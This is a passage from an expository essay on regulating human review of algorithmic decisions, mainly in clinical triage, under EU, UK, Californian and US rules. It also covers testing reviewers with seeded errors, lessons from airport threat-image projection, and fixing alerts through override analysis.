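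The "draws strongly" test measures how much a score influences a decision, not how carefully a reviewer checks it. If a score is nearly always right, a careful reviewer draws on it almost as strongly as one who approves every score without checking it. Treating the two reviewers alike is defensible in OQ's case, because she needed an explanation of her score no matter how carefully a bank employee had read her file.

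### What counts as meaningful review in Britain and California

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22, which generally prohibited significant decisions made by software alone. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most such decisions from February 5, 2026, if organisations put safeguards in place and let people challenge the result. Decisions that use health data or other sensitive information still face tighter limits.

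Under the new British law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, says in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), that a reviewer should have the authority to change the decision, be trained to understand the system's limits, and consider the relevant data. She must act before the decision takes effect. She should also review every decision, because spot checks leave the other decisions unreviewed.

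The draft sets no minimum review time, but its list of criteria is not exhaustive, and a reviewer with ten seconds can hardly consider a patient's history. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the reviewer was involved.

California's privacy regulations apply a comparable test. They give people rights over technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses its output without human involvement. The regulations, as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, count a reviewer as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

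An earlier draft of California's regulations also covered technology that only helped a person decide. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* reports that the state's privacy agency removed this coverage by deleting the word "facilitate". The campaign group predicts that companies will claim to have human monitoring that exists "in name only". The three-part test should defeat such claims, but only if someone checks what the reviewer does.

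### The AI Act's exemption for minor tasks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make human oversight of high-risk systems possible, so adding a reviewer is normally part of complying with the law rather than grounds for exemption. But Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses if they pose no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing" the outcome of a decision.

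Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems* lists four limited jobs, one of which a system must do to qualify: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns or departures from past decisions without replacing a person's assessment, or do preparatory work. Software that sorts incoming referral letters by department might qualify, but software that ranks the patients by urgency would be much harder to defend as preparation, because the ranking can determine who waits. The Act denies the exemption to any listed system that profiles people, for example by predicting something about their health.

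The European Commission published draft guidelines on these rules in May 2026. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) quotes the Commission's warning that a developer cannot take a system outside the rules "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Whether the rules apply depends on the purpose the developer describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The law firm Freshfields notes that human involvement can still help a developer argue that its system does only limited or preparatory work.

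A developer cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into several harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would assess them together, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*. However, the developer makes the first assessment, supervised by national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act.

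### One triage score under five rules

Suppose an emergency department uses software that scores each new patient's urgency from symptoms, medical history and one set of vital signs. A nurse must approve each score before the patient joins the queue. She can see the software's reasons and change the score. A proper check takes her four minutes, so 12 arrivals an hour require 48 minutes. If her other duties leave only 12 minutes an hour, she has one minute for each patient.

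| Rule | Nurse has four minutes | Nurse has one minute |
|---|---|---|
| US device exemption | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably does not apply, unless courts extend the SCHUFA reasoning | May apply, especially if she nearly always follows the score |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Do not apply if she reviews every score | Probably apply |
| California's test, used as a comparison | Counts as human involvement | Probably does not count |
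| AI Act Article 6(3) | Not exempt | Not exempt |

In the United States, a human reviewer's signature does not change how emergency triage software is classified, because triage is urgent. The FDA's closest example of software it regards as a device is a program that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major stroke centre. The signature makes no difference under the AI Act either, because emergency triage is on the high-risk list and the software predicts something about each patient's health.

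*What is ADM?* (2026), by Britain's ICO, uses hospital triage as an example and counts it as automated decision-making when no person is meaningfully involved. Because the triage score uses health data, the hospital would then need either the patient's explicit consent, or a contract or legal authority backed by a substantial public interest. An unconscious patient cannot consent, so the hospital has a strong reason to insist that a nurse's one-minute check is meaningful. EU hospitals would have a similar incentive under Article 22.

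California's privacy law mostly leaves patient records to separate medical-privacy laws, so its regulations probably would not apply to this hospital. Their test for human review is still useful here, because a nurse with one minute may know how to read the score and have the authority to change it, but she has no time to analyse anything else.

The American answer changes if the same nurse uses software to sort patients with chronic back pain. The FDA says it does not intend to regulate a program that recommends either conservative care or a referral to a spine surgeon, provided that a professional reviews the recommendation. It would regulate similar software as a device if the back pain followed an accident. Yet the nurse may have one minute for each patient in either clinic, and if the software sends a patient with a spinal tumour to physiotherapy, nobody may notice the mistake for months.

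### The case for these exemptions and the critics' reply

Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner, said the agency's 2026 revisions would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), who quote him in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the FDA made such substantial changes without asking for public comment. The best argument for Makary's approach is that a competent professional who understands a recommendation can reject a bad one, so premarket review of every guideline reminder would delay useful tools and prevent little harm.

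The British government also wanted to make automated decisions easier, and the ICO expects these decisions to be faster and more consistent. The European Commission describes the AI Act's high-risk category as limited and proportionate. An exemption can also reward good practice, because a company that pays for real human review avoids some of the cost of regulation.

Critics reply that a company can get the same benefit from a nominal review. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial they were required to sign. In 2024, only 1 percent of British businesses that handle digital personal data reported making automated decisions. The ICO observes in *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead, and infers that many of these systems keep some human involvement.

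That inference may be too generous. The ICO talked to more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. In a government survey of organisations that use AI, 84 percent said they checked its outputs, but only 67 percent reported significant checking, and even that figure is self-reported.

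Invented costs can illustrate the incentive to fake a review. Suppose that following the rules on automated decisions would cost a hospital £200,000 a year, a real review £150,000 and a nominal one £10,000, and that the fine for a nominal review is £500,000. If regulators could always tell the difference, the hospital would pay for the real review, and the exemption would have worked. But if the yearly chance of a fine is below 28 percent, the nominal review costs less on average.

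Rules that depend on the software's purpose avoid this problem, because the hospital gains nothing by adding a signature. Their drawback is that a hospital with excellent reviewers must meet the same requirements as one with none. That seems acceptable for emergency triage, since a regulator can read a developer's instructions but cannot watch a nurse at a busy desk.

A nominal exemption can also harm the reviewer. If software reaches a clinic without FDA review, she may be the first independent person to judge whether its recommendations are safe. Her signature helps exempt the software from regulation, and after an injury the developer can cite that signature as proof that she made the decision.

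The records that the ICO wants could make a nominal review easier to detect. Timestamps would show that a nurse approved 12 scores in 12 minutes, but not whether a nurse who took four minutes over a score spent that time on the patient.

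## How to test and repair human oversight

A hospital's records can show that a nurse approved an algorithm's score, but not whether she would have caught a wrong one. Ben Green (2021), who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the people who write such policies assume the oversight will work, and he wants agencies to show that it does before they use the software.

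### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green's central claim is that people usually cannot do the job these policies give them, and one of his own experiments supports it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Green and Chen gave participants a defendant's case file, with or without an algorithm's risk score, and asked them to make the pretrial decision. The score did not make participants more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in their decisions. Green told the Financial Times that real overseers also have many cases and work "on a tight schedule" (Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025)).

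Green also thinks these policies make bad software harder to challenge. Suppose a county buys a risk score that critics consider inaccurate, and responds by promising that a caseworker will make every final decision. If the caseworker can't tell accurate scores from inaccurate ones, families are no safer than before, but the county has a reply to complaints and the vendor has someone else to blame.

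He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes would work. The public would then review that case through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

A hospital that followed this approach would have to show that its nurses, with their usual number of patients, reject a sepsis model's false alerts much more often than its true ones. It could not defend the model just by saying that nurses may reject its alerts. Green writes about government, and a private hospital has no voters to consult, so a regulator or a committee that includes staff and patients would have to take their place.

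### Why others would keep the reviewer

The best argument for keeping a human reviewer is that nobody can test for every failure in advance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes this argument about AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, but it also applies to simpler software. In Allegheny County, for example, the hotline workers were the families' only safeguard against the faulty risk scores. The paper also warns that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reading its finished output, so it supports supervising the system while it works rather than signing off at the end.

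Defenders can also question how well Green's evidence applies to real work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. But this gap also weakens the defenders' own case, because they have few field studies showing that oversight succeeds.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes "fictional human oversight", which looks like control but has little effect. It proposes that institutions check whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection they need to disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes varying oversight with the stakes, so that people monitor routine decisions in bulk and examine the riskiest ones individually.

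Green and his critics could therefore agree about a hospital that tests both its software and its reviewers, but they would still disagree about one that has no evidence either way. Green would keep the software out, while a defender might use it with a nurse watching, especially if patients are dying of sepsis that nobody notices. The defender's choice is reasonable for a short trial that measures what the nurse catches, but much harder to justify after five years without measurement.

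A checklist does not measure how well people oversee a system. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) gives examples of questions a checklist might include, such as whether the overseer knows that people trust software too much and whether the system has a stop button. A hospital could tick both boxes even if its nurses caught no errors. The alternative is to observe whether overseers detect and correct wrong outputs, but according to the paper, such studies require considerable expertise.

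### Running a seeded-error test

A seeded error is a recommendation known to be wrong that a tester places among real ones to see whether reviewers catch it. The errors should be ones the software could plausibly make. They can come from past incidents or known weaknesses, such as reading a missing laboratory value as zero. They should also vary in difficulty, because even a poor reviewer would do well on a test with only obvious errors.

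Experts must also agree on the right answer without seeing the software's. Agreement is difficult in complicated cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a trial with 228 physicians, found that those without AI advice chose an optimal treatment in only 47.1 percent of decisions. A tester who used such cases might count a defensible disagreement as a missed error.

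In *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI's work in science, the tester establishes the answer independently, changes one known detail, and then compares reviewers who get neutral instructions with reviewers asked to audit the output. If nurses catch errors only when told to look, they have the skill but do not normally use it, so more training is unlikely to help. The protocol comes from an organic-chemistry case and would need validation with clinical cases before a hospital relied on it.

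The safest place to insert the errors is a simulation, with invented patients and the interruptions of a normal shift. A live test is more realistic but can hurt someone. If the tester shows a false low-risk score for a real patient, a second person who knows the true score must be ready to restore it as soon as the nurse responds, and before anyone acts on the false score or copies it into the record. A hospital should not run live tests where a delay of a minute or two could harm a patient.

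The tester counts how many errors a nurse catches and how many correct recommendations the nurse overrides. Without the second count, a nurse who rejected everything would score well.

| | Nurse overrides | Nurse follows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seeded errors | 18 | 12 |
| 270 correct recommendations | 8 | 262 |

She caught 60 percent of the errors and wrongly overrode 3 percent of the correct recommendations, a ratio of about 20. If the real software is wrong 5 percent of the time, the earlier break-even formula requires a ratio above 19, so hers is barely enough. The tester has to use the software's real error rate because the simulation's 10 percent rate would set the threshold too low, at 9.

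### What a small test can prove

Thirty seeded errors are enough to detect a reviewer who rubber-stamps recommendations. If she catches each error independently with probability d, the probability that she misses all 30 is (1 − d)³⁰. With a catch rate of 10 percent, that is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. So if she catches none, the tester can be roughly 95 percent confident that her true catch rate is below 10 percent. For any test with no catches, 3 divided by the number of errors approximates this upper limit.

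| Seeded errors, none caught | Highest catch rate still plausible (95 percent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

A manager who plants five errors and sees none caught has learned little, because a reviewer who catches 40% of errors would miss all five about one time in 13.

Good performance is harder to confirm than terrible performance. The nurse who caught 18 of 30 errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 41 to 77 percent. Her true rate of false overrides, of which she made 8, could be as high as 5 percent, which would reduce her ratio to 12 and mean that her overrides do more harm than good. The calculation also treats the errors as independent. The tester would learn much less from 30 versions of the same misread laboratory value, or from 30 errors on one exhausting night, than from 30 independent errors.

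### Fake bombs in airport baggage

Airports have run a permanent programme of this kind for decades. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle back to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. In 2000 the American aviation regulator was introducing software that showed baggage screeners fictional guns and other threats and recorded their responses, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

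Threat-image projection software tests screeners by adding a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the scans of between 1 and 4 percent of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was fictional. If it was, she has to examine the bag again without the added image, so the test cannot hide a real weapon. Screeners also see threats more often this way, which should help them stay alert.

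In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more projected threats also did better in the covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's projection score raised the odds of passing a covert test by almost half.

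But screeners found the projected threats more easily than the real items, of which they caught 79 percent. Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that someone who finds 90 percent of projected threats would also find 90 percent of real ones. A hospital should likewise be careful not to treat its nurses' score on seeded errors as the share of real errors they catch.

The study also shows how much data is needed to judge one screener fairly. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true differences between people. To reach a reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough comparison, each screener had to see between 93 and 189 images, depending on the half-year. Decisions that affect someone's job ideally need a reliability above 0.9, which took between 357 and 728 images. In the final half-year, no screener had seen that many.

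A nurse who gets 40 alerts a shift, 3 percent of them seeded errors, would see an average of 1.2 seeded errors per shift. At the airport's lowest figures, a hospital would need 78 of her shifts for a rough comparison and about 300 for a decision about her job. Ten such nurses would together see more than 30 seeded errors in three shifts each. Applying figures for bags to patients is only approximate, but it suggests a hospital could test a ward within a week and still be unable to judge an individual nurse after a year.

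### When reviewers know about the test

The airport's screeners knew that the software was monitoring them. This does little harm in a permanent programme, because any extra alertness becomes part of ordinary work. But a hospital that announced a single week of testing would measure its nurses when they were more careful than usual.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners considered about a third of the projected images unrealistic. Detection at the airport they studied improved over the four years, but they could not tell how much of the improvement came from skill and how much from seeing the same images again. They advise airports to replace easy images once the average detection rate approaches 90 percent.

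Knowing about a test can also create a new danger. A screener who learns that an image was not a projected threat may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Similarly, a nurse who sees a strange risk score might assume it is a test and wait for someone to correct it.

The airport system could not measure false alarms, because it did not separate them from bags that screeners stopped for other reasons, such as too much liquid. Without that count, a screener could improve her score by stopping more bags. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores. Penalties give screeners a reason to study the test images instead of the bags.

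### Asking for a first judgment

If a ward fails its test, one way to repair oversight is to have workers record their own judgment before the software shows its recommendation, so that they have a view to defend. In part of *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, five junior specialists diagnosed patients first and then saw the AI's suggestions. They corrected some of their mistakes but occasionally replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, so recording a judgment first does not prevent automation bias.

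The order in which the clinician and the AI give their opinions may not be essential. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, but clinicians working with the AI did not necessarily do better than the AI alone.

First judgments would take a nurse 80 minutes a shift, at two minutes for each of 40 alerts. They also suit a radiologist, who would read the scan anyway, better than a nurse whose patient nobody suspected of having sepsis before the alert. In the difficult sepsis cases, where unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment less than half the time, many first judgments would be wrong.

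Recording the first judgment lets the hospital calculate, once it learns the right diagnosis, how often the software led someone to correct a mistake and how often it led someone to abandon a right answer. Without that record, the hospital can't detect either kind of change.

### Showing uncertainty

Displaying the software's confidence level takes almost no staff time. But the evidence that it helps reviewers perform better is weak, since Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit.

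Uncertainty may be more useful for deciding which alerts to check. The nurse who could check only 10 of her 40 alerts caught 15 percent of the errors, assuming she chose the 10 at random and caught 60 percent of the errors among them. If the 10 alerts with the lowest confidence scores contained 60 percent of all errors, she would catch 36 percent by checking those instead, with no extra staff. This works only if the software's errors tend to have low confidence scores, so the hospital would have to test the scores as well. The nurse should also remain free to check a high-confidence recommendation that looks odd to her.

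### Reason codes

Many systems ask workers to select a reason when they override an alert. This takes a few seconds, and busy people give it little thought. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined millions of overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7 percent of them, and for 43.3 percent they chose "physician approved override", which does not explain why the physician approved it. Staff typed their own reason in fewer than 1 in 200 cases, and 68 percent of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

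Reasons specific to the alert can be more informative. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, primary-care doctors received an alert about treating high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease and overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 283 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement. They wanted a better reading before acting on the advice, but the override rate alone would make this sensible check look like disagreement.

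Neither study tested whether giving a reason makes people think harder. The case for reason codes therefore depends on what the hospital learns from them. The hospital should keep the list short and make the field optional if nobody will read the answers.

### Second readers and protected time

A second reader can catch what the first one misses, provided she doesn't know the first one's answer. But if a proper check takes six minutes, a second reading of all 40 alerts would add four hours of work to each nurse's shift. Checking only the four decisions that could do the most harm would add 24 minutes.

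Software can be the second reader instead. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied AI Consult, which reviewed clinicians' decisions during real visits and gave a red alert for the most serious problems. Over time, clinicians with the tool made fewer of these mistakes even before it alerted them. They kept practising their own judgment, and the software seems to have improved it. But results got worse towards the end of the study among the clinicians who left the most red alerts unresolved, and the study suggests they may have been disengaged.

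Protected review time means that a worker has no other duties while she checks recommendations. Similarly, EU rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes during that period. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation-security research centre, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more after ten minutes. Detection fell by only 2 percent at first, then declined faster.

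These findings support regular breaks from concentrated checking more than any particular number of minutes per alert. A hospital can work out how much time its nurses need by repeating a seeded-error test with different workloads. If nurses catch 20 percent of errors when they have 90 seconds per alert and 60 percent when they have six minutes, managers can see how many more errors nurses would catch if extra staff gave them that time.

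### Practice without the tool

Workers can do some cases without software to keep up their skills. In the colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found fewer growths after they had begun using it than before. That is a reason to try regular practice without AI, but the study did not test whether it helps. Switching off a useful tool for one shift in ten would also deprive patients on that shift of its help.

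Practising on old cases is safer. A nurse could assess 20 past patients a month without the software's scores and then see what happened to them. At three minutes each, this would take an hour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends training people on cases where the system is known to be wrong, so the hospital could reuse its seeded errors once the test is over. Whether an hour a month preserves skill is unknown, so the hospital would need to compare nurses who practise with those who do not.

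### Reporting without punishment

Tests cover only the errors that someone thought to plant. Workers encounter other errors, but may not report them if they could lose their jobs for doing so. American aviation has dealt with this problem since 1976 through NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports of hazards and of their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the FAA, so a pilot doesn't have to report her mistakes to the agency that can suspend her licence. NASA removes identifying details before adding a report to a public database. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement actions, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes.

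A pilot also has a personal reason to report. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of from another source, but it generally won't fine her or suspend her licence if she reported the violation within ten days. Among other conditions, the violation must have been inadvertent and her first in five years.

A hospital group could copy this by having an outside body collect reports from nurses who overrode a correct alert or followed one they doubted. The nurse would describe what she saw on the screen, how much time she had and what she feared would happen if she disagreed. The outside body would remove her name before sharing the report with the hospital and the developer. The time limit would encourage prompt reports, and the exclusion for deliberate violations would partly answer the hospitals' complaint that protection shields bad care.

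Copying the exclusion for accidents would be more controversial, because a nurse whose patient was badly hurt would lose protection when she needed it most. The scheme would still cover near misses, which are more common than injuries and often have the same causes. NASA's protection also covers only penalties from the FAA, whereas a nurse mostly fears punishment by her employer, so the hospital would have to agree to be bound.

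Voluntary reports cannot show how often something goes wrong. Ten reports about one sepsis tool could mean that the tool is unusually bad, or that the manager of one ward is more diligent than most about reporting problems. Voluntary reports are most useful for identifying a problem that someone can then measure.

### Finding faulty software in pooled overrides

Override records can also reveal faults in the system. One worker's override rate is weak evidence about that worker, but when hundreds of people reject the same alert, the problem is more likely to be the alert than the workers.

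In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) studied the remarks clinicians typed when they overrode alerts at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group. Of the 282 alert rules active over nearly two years, 120 had at least ten comments. The researchers read samples of the comments and checked the rules against patients' records. They found 62 broken rules and another 13 that needed improvement, together more than a quarter of all the active rules.

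One rule warned clinicians when a patient on digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent potassium test. Clinicians objected that the patient's potassium was normal or that the test had been done. The rule misfired whenever the laboratory had entered a word, such as "hemolyzed", instead of a number. After the hospital group fixed it, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. Another rule, which drew the comment "you are stupid" from one clinician, recommended beta blockers to patients who were already taking one because it did not recognise the drug carvedilol.

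The number of comments was useless for finding broken rules, and ranking by it did slightly worse than chance. Anger worked better. When the researchers ranked rules by the share of comments that contained irritated words or punctuation, 16 of the top 20 had a fault, compared with about 12 in a random selection. The comments were so short that the group decided to have staff read all of them every day. Where there are too many to read, a language model can summarise them, as researchers did in *Why do users override alerts?*

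Mayo Clinic used override data rather than comments to find problem alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of alert that interrupted hospital staff in the first half of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The researchers grouped the data by profession, hospital and department, then asked an expert panel and staff why people were rejecting those alerts.

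Staff took no action on 98 percent of the alerts that told nurses a patient might be suicidal. The panel blamed the design, because the alert responded to diagnoses such as depression in the patient's history, even if the patient was in hospital for something else, and gave the nurse no way to act on it from within the alert. A manager looking at individual records might have concluded that the nurses were careless about suicide.

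Overrides of another alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. The technical team found no fault in the alert's logic. Interviews showed that Mayo had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around then, and that bedside nurses, many of them new, thought infection-control staff should handle the alert. The researchers recommended showing it only to those staff. Testing the software's accuracy would not have found this problem, because the alert worked as programmed.

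A hospital can do all this without ranking nurses. It can remove names and combine data from small teams before analysts see it, and keep the records away from managers who write appraisals. An analyst who needs to understand a particular override can ask for a volunteer from the ward to explain it. Analysts may then miss a clinician who repeatedly makes dangerous mistakes, so the hospital still needs ordinary reviews of patient care.

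Pooled overrides also miss alerts that fail to appear, because staff can't override them or complain about them in a comment. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that faults often persist for long periods, and that missing alerts are the hardest to detect. Many hospitals keep fictional patient records for testing software. They can test for missing alerts by regularly entering a fictional patient who should set off each important alert and checking that it appears.
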